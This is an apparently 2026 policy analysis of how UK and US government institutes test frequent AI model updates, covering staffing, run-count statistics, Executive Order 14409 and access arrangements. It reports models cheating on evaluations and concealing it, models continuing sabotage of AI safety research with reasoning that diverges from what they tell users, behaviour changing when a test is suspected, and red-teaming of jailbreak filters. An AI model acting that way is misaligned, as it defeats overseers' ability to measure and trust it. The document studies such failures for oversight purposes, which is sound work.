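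Under a strict version of this rule, the outside findings on o1 would have expired on 17 December 2024 unless somebody showed that they still applied. If the rule covered every update, a model that changes every few weeks would have hardly any valid findings. But if developers could decide which updates were too small to count, they could keep old findings valid by calling a change incremental, as OpenAI did with o1. Testers could avoid both problems by setting the limit in advance, for instance by letting a finding expire if the public version scores more than 15 points higher on the control tasks.

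## Choosing what to rerun when the next release is weeks away

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 15 weekdays later. A team that wanted 20 business days with each model before its release would have had to start testing Fable 5.1 on 4 August and Opus 5.5 on 25 August, with a week of overlap. The Mythos releases were further apart. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Mythos 5 followed about two months later with modest gains on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

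### How many testers the pace would require

If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta each released eight updates a year, there would be 40 updates to test. Anthropic made at least eight notable releases between February and November 2026, while xAI and Meta probably made fewer. If a team of 12 spent 20 business days on each update, with three people for each of the four risks in the EU Code, the testing would take 9,600 person-days a year. That is full-time work for about 44 people, assuming each works 220 days a year.

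This leaves out the time needed to build new tests, and any model from outside the five companies. In July 2026, for example, the British and American institutes assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to UK AISI's blog. The work would also come in bursts. Six of the releases in the record above date from September 2026, and running six full tests at once would take 72 people.

UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, although The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its total staff at roughly 100. Testing every update would therefore occupy nearly half the staff, who are also responsible for research on safeguards, alignment and ways of controlling AI agents.

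The American centre, CAISI, has much less. The think tank IFP puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million and the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate the centre could pay 43 people if it spent nothing on computing, so testing every update would use up its whole budget. The president requested $27 million for 2027, which would pay for 77 people on the same assumptions. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, has said it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

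Computing costs are also rising. UK AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in a single attempt at a simulated attack on a company network, and it expects that scores would rise further with more tokens. The institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

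### An order for 15 working days

Testers can't give every update a full test, so they must quickly decide which ones need it. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they show something concerning or surprising, the institute moves on to standard tests, which take another one to two weeks and include some expert red teaming. The heaviest tier can take several weeks and include uplift trials. The institute called these tiers a work in progress.

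Sorting updates this way would cut the staff needed from 44 people to about 18, assuming four people spent five days on each of the 40 updates and a third of the updates then got the full test.

For a single update, a tester with 15 working days could divide them roughly like this:

| Days | Work | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the version and check that the software runs properly with it | The identifier differs from the one the developer promised |
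| 2–5 | Run a short fixed set of tests on the new model and an older one | A score moves, or lies near a threshold |
| 6–10 | Add attempts and improve elicitation, but only for those scores | The change persists in fresh runs |
| 11–13 | Look for new behaviour and try new tools | Anything the fixed set couldn't have caught |
| 14–15 | Report to the developer, and repeat a few tests on the final checkpoint | The final checkpoint scores differently |

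The software check on the first day matters because an update can break a test. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, froze its set-up on one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. Opus 5 came out after the runs were finished, and the frozen version couldn't run it. Every request failed before the model gave a usable answer, so a tester who counted the failures as the model's own would have reported a score of zero. The paper excluded those failures, tested Opus 5 on a newer version of Claude Code, and disclosed the exception. This was reasonable, since rerunning all the earlier models on the newer version would have been costly, but part of any gap between Opus 5 and the older models could now come from the software.

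The fixed set should contain only tasks that can still show a change. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every current frontier model had solved all of UK AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026, so rerunning them would reveal little unless the update had made the model worse. Even the institute's longest narrow cyber tasks, which would take a human expert eight hours or more, are no longer hard enough. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, despite a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

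UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the compromise behind the cap. The institute keeps it low so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. A tester who also needs to know the new model's full ability has to run a second, smaller set of tests with a much larger budget. Older models can get fewer of these long runs. In its network simulation, UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, but gave Claude Opus 4.5 only five, plus 15 shorter ones.

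Statistical tools can further reduce the number of runs. The institute's free program optstop keeps running a test where the result is uncertain, and stops once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports saving 57% to 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks without affecting the scores. For a test with 200 questions asked ten times each, the size that *Knowing When to Stop* gives as representative, that leaves between 60 and 860 runs instead of 2,000. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) reports an 80% saving with a similar idea on a leaderboard for models that interpret images.

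These savings come from large sets of short questions. A tester who can run only ten long attempts has few to cut. The program also requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a single rare success may be what the tester is looking for. To compare two versions, the tester should set the required precision tighter than the smallest difference that would matter, or sampling may stop too early to tell the versions apart.

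Time for testing new behaviour is the hardest to protect, because every delay in the earlier steps reduces it. That time is still needed because a fixed set of tests only repeats old questions. In 2024, UK AISI listed changes that might call for new tests even on an old model, such as a web search tool, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or further training for a particular field. Outsiders can also create a need for new tests by publishing better agent software or a new jailbreak.

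### What ten runs can show

"The Last Ones" is UK AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished it in six of ten. It commented that later versions of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best AI can do, even without a new release.

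That is a sensible warning, but three successes in ten for the older checkpoint and six in ten for the newer one are weak evidence that the newer one was better. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that a gap at least this wide would turn up about 37% of the time if both checkpoints had the same true success rate. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes to reach the usual 5% level.

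The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for that comparison is about 0.21. Two results in the same direction make a real gain more likely, but they aren't conclusive.

A few runs are enough to show that a model can do something. A single completed attack on "Cooling Tower" proves the ability exists, which may matter more than the exact success rate to a government preparing its defences. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic had also given the newer checkpoint to its partners, so for a time the published results covered an earlier version than the one in use.

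Small counts also make rankings between companies unreliable. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. In the institute's next report, GPT-5.5 had three. Whether the institute reran the test or scored it differently, the change was as large as the original gap between the two models.

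The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. For success rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the runs per version is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Old version succeeds | New version succeeds | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 385 |
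| 30% | 40% | About 355 |
| 10% | 30% | About 60 |
| 30% | 60% | About 40 |

At 100 million tokens per attempt, 385 runs would use up to 38.5 billion tokens for each version. They would also cover only one simulation, and a model might have improved only on that one. For most updates, 40 runs on each of several tasks would be a better use of the money.

If the true success rates were 30% for the old model and 60% for the new one, ten runs of each would give a statistically significant result only about one time in eight. A tester who extended a test only after a significant result would miss most real gains of this size. A better rule is to extend whenever the new model has at least two more successes in ten than the old one, which would catch the same gain about three times in four. For an unchanged model that succeeds half the time, this rule would raise a false alarm about a quarter of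 the time, but a false alarm only means running the test some more. The tester should then judge the difference on the extra runs alone, because the first ten prompted the extension.

### When cheating decides the score

More runs don't help if nobody can agree how to score them. METR had this problem with the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated so often. Besides counting the cheating as failure or as success, METR tried leaving those attempts out, which gave a third figure:

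| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered this figure no more robust than the other two, so the test produced no usable number.

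UK AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried it, and that models often didn't mention it in their chain of thought or admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). At Sol's rate of 12.6%, ten runs have about a 74% chance of including at least one attempt to cheat. If one attempt succeeds and nobody notices, the model's score on those ten runs rises by ten percentage points.

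Testers therefore need time to read the transcripts before they compare versions, even on a short schedule. They may also need to close the loophole or reword the instructions. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so testers also have to rerun the reference model after any such change.

### The same sabotage tests on successive Claude models

UK AISI's three-day sabotage test of Opus 4.6 was the second round in a series that covers several generations of Claude. In each round, the institute gives the model AI safety work in a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI company, then checks whether the model covertly sabotages that work. Another model simulates the users and software it interacts with. Automated graders flag suspicious cases, and people review them.

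| Results published | Models before release | Other models | Sabotage that the model began | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | None found | Frequent for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | None found | 26% for Opus 4.6, 60% and 62% for the others |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | None found | Near zero for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |

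Much of the early work went into making the simulation believable. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, compared it with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. On ordinary tasks, the best model could pick out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high.

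By April 2026, UK AISI had 297 scenarios and a new test in which the model takes over a task where earlier steps already show attempted sabotage. Graders check whether the model corrects the problem or continues the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that when Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the institute doesn't know why.

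By the formula above, telling a 7% rate from a 3% rate would take about 460 trials per model. Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios, if each counts as one independent trial, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a company that uses the model for thousands of research tasks could still see many cases.

The zero for Opus 4.7 may be less reassuring than it seems. The model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) found that it mentioned the possibility of being tested notably more often than the other models did. All four models in that round could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the testers asked.

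Comparing numbers across rounds is also risky. In the first round, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. In the second, it did so in about 11%. Sonnet 4.5 was already public in both rounds, so the difference probably comes from the scenarios or the counting method. The institute included at least one model from the previous round each time, which makes it possible to follow the trend. For example, the sharp fall in refusals from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 can be measured because both models faced the same version of the test.

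## US and UK government testing and how far it reaches updates

UK AISI could follow several generations of Claude in its sabotage tests because Anthropic kept giving it new models before release. No law required this, and the American centre, CAISI, also depends on developers' consent. During 2026 it became harder to find out which updates either government was testing. In June, American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and the administration began setting up a separate, secret review of models that are good at hacking. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers until American testers had finished.

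### CAISI's agreements and its forty evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for testing before a model is public, assessment after release, and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't mention Meta or name the earlier partners, which are presumably OpenAI and Anthropic, both partners since 2024.

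Developers frequently give CAISI model versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government can join the tests, and the interagency TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which probably helps with questions about weapons that staff couldn't discuss elsewhere.

The announcements are the only evidence of whether the agreements cover updates, because the texts aren't public. In 2024 the American institute expected to receive "major new models". The 2026 announcement omits the word "major" and refers to AI models "before they are publicly available". Read literally, that includes point releases. But the agreements only "enable" evaluation, and the announcement doesn't commit developers to offer every version for testing.

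The US centre, CAISI, said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That count seems to include assessments after release as well as pre-deployment tests. Public documents name CAISI as a tester of at least seven OpenAI and Anthropic releases by then: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. At least four of the seven were updates.

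That leaves more than 30 evaluations. Some were probably of Chinese models, which CAISI can download without permission if the developer publishes the weights. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions published assessments of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other evaluations may have been repeated tests of one model at different stages.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

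President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of the order concerns the defence of government computer systems. Section 3 concerns the release of new models, and its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a process in five steps:

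1. Government agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
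5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The order gave the agencies 60 days to set this up. It put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber security agency) in charge. They were to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

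Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, about the EU Code's minimum for an adequate test. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer three and still comply. The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer could keep training the model in between, and the public might receive a version that the government never saw.

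Section 3 also rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The government can also use export controls. Later in June the Commerce Department imposed them on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyber-attacks. Anthropic responded by restricting access for all users, inside and outside the United States (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department then allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and it lifted the restrictions after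 nearly three weeks, as NDTV reported. For a developer deciding whether to submit an update voluntarily, an early review might prevent a sudden block after release, but it might also give officials a reason to impose one.

### Whether an update to a covered model is covered again

The order has no rule for updates. The agencies may have written one into the framework that implements it, but the framework is secret. Semafor reported on 4 August that the agencies had finished it on time and that the White House was about to brief companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. In September CBS News found no indication of when the White House might publish the framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place.

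The order can be read in two ways. The more natural reading is that each version is judged separately, because the label depends on passing a threshold of ability. An update that is at least as good at hacking as a covered model would then be covered too. An update is also a "model under development" until its release, which fits this reading. On the other reading, the government reviews a model line once, before trusted partners first get it, and does not review later versions. This would be much easier for everybody, since the partners would already have been chosen.

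The first reading gives different results for different kinds of update:

| Change | Covered, if each version is judged separately? |
|---|---|
| A covered model gets better at hacking | Yes, but the developer has to volunteer it |
| A model just below the threshold gets better at hacking | Yes, if it passes, but the developer may not ask |
| A covered model has the same ability but looser filters | Probably, though the benchmarks may not measure the change |
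| A model gets better at biology but not at hacking | No, unless it already passes the cyber threshold |
| A covered model goes from trusted partners to the public unchanged | The order provides no second review |

The second row is probably the most worrying, because the developer has to notice that its update has come close to a threshold it may not know. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so some companies may have a good idea of where the threshold is while others may not. Semafor noted that if the framework stayed secret, companies that the White House hadn't briefed would have trouble deciding whether to take part.

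Under the first reading, time is a problem because reviews can overlap. If the government had been given the full 30 days with each of Anthropic's two September releases, it would have had both models at once for about nine days. The NSA may have enough staff for that, but its staffing for this work and the number of models it has reviewed are not public.

OpenAI has taken part at least once, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told Axios that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. Astra was a new model, so this doesn't show what happens to updates. It does show that published lists of testers can be incomplete, because no American agency is among the outside testers named for Astra.

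### The halt in CAISI's publications

Shortly after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order, and to remove its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Wall Street Journal attributed this to people familiar with the matter in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and took part in the assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

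The halt was also part of a dispute over who should test models. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted to preserve CAISI's role and in June called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. White House advisers such as David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by anybody could slow deployment. In July the administration started Gold Eagle, a programme for reporting software vulnerabilities that did not include CAISI.

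The halt lasted longer than the 60 days the order allowed for setting up the new process. On 8 November Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials told her that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the publications had stopped.

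The centre had three directors in 2026, including an acting one. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and left the centre within a week, in April. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has run the centre since then. Burke puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, a third less than IFP's estimate and about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

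The administration hasn't publicly explained the halt. It didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks. The order's references to insider risk, cyber security and the protection of developers' intellectual property suggest some reasons for secrecy. A senior official later gave another reason when discussing the British institute, saying the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners.

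The government has good reasons to keep some details of its tests secret. If it published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become less useful. A detailed report on a new ability could also help attackers before anybody had fixed the weaknesses involved. But a list of the versions tested, with the dates and subjects covered, would reveal far less. If a model were already on sale, an attacker would probably learn little from knowing that the NSA had tested it in March.

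The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since there are no published criteria now.

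The federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the research centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That argument is more convincing for a major new model than for an update. Assessors who joined the review of each version would use some of the same 30 days, and an update often has less time to spare. An independent check of the benchmarks would take less time and money, since one check could serve for many versions.

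Burke's report, available in full in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, quotes several other critics. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role government testing has if companies also hire their own evaluators. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That may be true, but the public wouldn't learn which updates the centre had tested just because it had more money.

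### How Britain got access, and how it lost some of it

UK AISI also gets models before release under voluntary agreements. On 16 June a government minister told peers that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the record of Lords proceedings. Ministers are therefore less secretive than Kanishka Narayan's answer in January suggested. They occasionally name a model, but they don't publish a complete list.

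Members of parliament also had difficulty getting information from the institute. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when parliament wasn't sitting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) asked for a reply by 15 September.

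That month de Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. De Zoete said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that its relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

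The phrase may describe what the institute aims for, or only what it had managed to get. If it describes the aim, it excludes modest point releases. But the institute had retested Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint, so its staff saw some value in testing small updates.

It may still have been able to learn something about Mythos 5.1 by testing the public version, Fable 5.1, after release. But Fable's filters would have interfered with a hacking test, and any results would have come too late to affect the release.

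### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from Cairncross's office. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Publicly, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the American government and both companies.

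The request may not be why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico's report, and the date of the request isn't public. Anthropic's explanation was that only certain American organisations had the model. Export controls in June had already restricted Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners for a time, so Anthropic may have had its own reasons to be careful with the next version.

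The American official also told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is true and the policy led to the decision on Mythos 5.1, the White House was treating a point release as a new frontier model. This is the best public evidence that the American review covers updates, but it is weak because it rests on one anonymous remark and an unconfirmed link between the request and Mythos 5.1.

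A rule that the US tests first would probably affect updates more than major models. If the American review took 30 days and the British institute then took 20 business days, testing would take 58 days in total. By then, a company that releases a new version every three to five weeks would have at least one newer version ready. The company might let both governments test at the same time, as they did with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the White House made its request to prevent that. The British institute would probably get the model late or test it only after release.

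On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, and that developers could again share models with the British institute before release. Reuters couldn't get a comment from the president's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, so both the request and the reversal are known only from press reports.

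On the Monday after that report, Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all of them, according to the Indian Express. The White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model doesn't show that Anthropic had resumed sharing its own. The announcement also doesn't show whether the institute got Argon before its release. When asked whether access was secure, Narayan said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

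Better evidence came in November from UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows that the institute had early access to at least one American point release after the reported reversal. It is unclear whether the institute also tested Anthropic's November releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### Proposals for a legal right of access

Byrne's committee took up the subject in October. It questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on how they work with the institute, and then heard from the institute, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), came out on 18 November. It warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, and lists the lack of legal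 powers to obtain access among ten gaps in British safeguards.

A House of Commons select committee wants an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session and recommends a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims and delay or prohibit a release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises these powers, which would apply while a model is still in development. That would suit updates quite well, since the regulator could ask about the next version before the developer had finished it.

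A British law would have done less to resolve the September dispute. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. Britain could keep an untested update off its market, but if the White House had told the developer to wait, British customers might get the update later than everyone else. The British government would have to decide whether the delay was justified for a point release with no known new danger.

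Andy Burnham, the prime minister, also wants an international agreement. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks of AI, and he offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he wants governments to agree on this principle and three others in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The reported principles don't cover how soon experts would get a model or whether they could check it again after an update.

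## Standing government access in place of one-off tests

*Standing access* means continuing access across successive versions of a model, so governments would not have to negotiate over every release. No developer appears to have given a government full standing access, but the American and British institutes had several parts of it in 2025.

### The parts of standing access

A complete arrangement would have seven parts:

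- *Lasting credentials.* The tester keeps its accounts between releases, with enough capacity to run large tests. The accounts also cover older versions, because testers need to rerun reference models that the developer may have replaced.
- *New checkpoints by default.* The developer supplies every checkpoint that it is considering for release, without waiting for a request.
- *Notice of each update.* The developer tells the tester in advance that an update is coming and describes the changes to its training, tools, filters and system prompt.
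- *A reduced-safeguards version.* The tester gets one with each update, alongside the version with all its filters.
- *Agreed repeat tests.* Both sides know which tests the tester will run on every version, though the tester can keep the questions private.
- *A route for findings.* Named people on each side handle results, and the developer has a deadline for replying.
- *Rules on secrecy and publication.* These settle who may see the results and when the tester may publish them.

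The second part probably matters most because it changes the default. With one-off tests, a developer can release an untested update by not contacting the tester, who may not know about it. Once the tester has standing access, a developer that wants to avoid testing has to decide to withhold a version, and the tester can ask why.

Some of the other parts would solve practical problems. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models during a test, and have switched to weaker versions when their servers were overloaded, without telling the testers. Proper notice would deal with both problems. Brundage and colleagues also list software faults that appear only after hours of testing, which notice would not help with.

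### Repeated work with the institutes in 2025

On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of its work with the two institutes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research and evaluations with the security improvements the companies described. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Both statements are short, so nearly all the detail comes from the developers.

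Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into an ongoing partnership, with access at various stages of a model's development. CAISI and AISI tested successive versions of Anthropic's jailbreak filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and its update, Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave them copies that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then see whether it got past the defences. They could also see how the filters scored each attempt. At critical times, they were in touch with Anthropic every day.

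Anthropic says this testing of the filters took place both before and after deployment. Opus 4.1 therefore probably belongs under "earlier checkpoint", although METR's evaluation alone would put it under "after release only". Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether the institutes had the new model itself before release or only the new filters.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI deliberately did not tie the work to one launch. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again, which produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI also switched off its automatic bans for the testers and let them read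 the reasoning of the models that monitor users. Some of the weaknesses would have been much harder to find without these advantages, which real attackers would not have.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is the best evidence that extra time changed a conclusion. The team studied the product through early access and later tested the released version. It found two weaknesses but at first considered them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. On further analysis, it found a way to combine them with a different kind of attack. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would probably have reported the two weaknesses as harmless.

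In a similar case, Anthropic reports that it redesigned the structure of its filters after a discovery by the institutes, instead of patching the single fault. The testers also built a system that automatically strengthens weak attacks. They could have built it for a single test, but it becomes more useful with each new version of the filters.

OpenAI concludes that ongoing work can go deeper and produce more value than one-off tests before release. This is plausible, but the institutes also had unusually deep access and a lot of staff time, and nobody ran a short test of the same systems for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from continuity. Nearly all the work also concerned safeguards and product security, where a developer can fix a fault in days and send back a new version, but a developer can't remove a model's knowledge of virology that quickly. The closest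 example of ongoing testing of a model's own behaviour is UK AISI's series of sabotage tests on successive Claude models, where the main gain was that results could be compared across models.

### What the 2026 agreements add

A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST's May announcement of the new agreements mentions "post-deployment assessment", but the 2024 memoranda already provided for access "prior to and following" a model's public release.

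A right to test after release adds little on its own, since anyone can test a public model. It becomes valuable if the institute also keeps a version of the model with reduced safeguards and hears about the next update in time to test it. The table compares the seven parts with the 2025 work and with what NIST has announced about the 2026 agreements. The full texts of those agreements may contain more.

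| Part | Work in 2025 | 2026 agreements, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting credentials | Probably, since the work lasted for months | Assessment after release, with no details of accounts |
| New checkpoints by default | Access to several versions, but no sign of a default | Testing before release, but no promise of every version |
| Notice of each update | No formal notice described | Not mentioned |
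| Reduced-safeguards version | Yes | "Frequently" |
| Agreed repeat tests | Repeated attacks on improved safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Route for findings | Weekly or daily contact | Information-sharing and regular feedback |
| Secrecy and publication | Developers published accounts; terms not public | Classified testing possible; terms not public |

NIST also says the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". This may mean that developers can hand over an update without renegotiating, or equally that the parties settle the details each time.

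### One update under both arrangements

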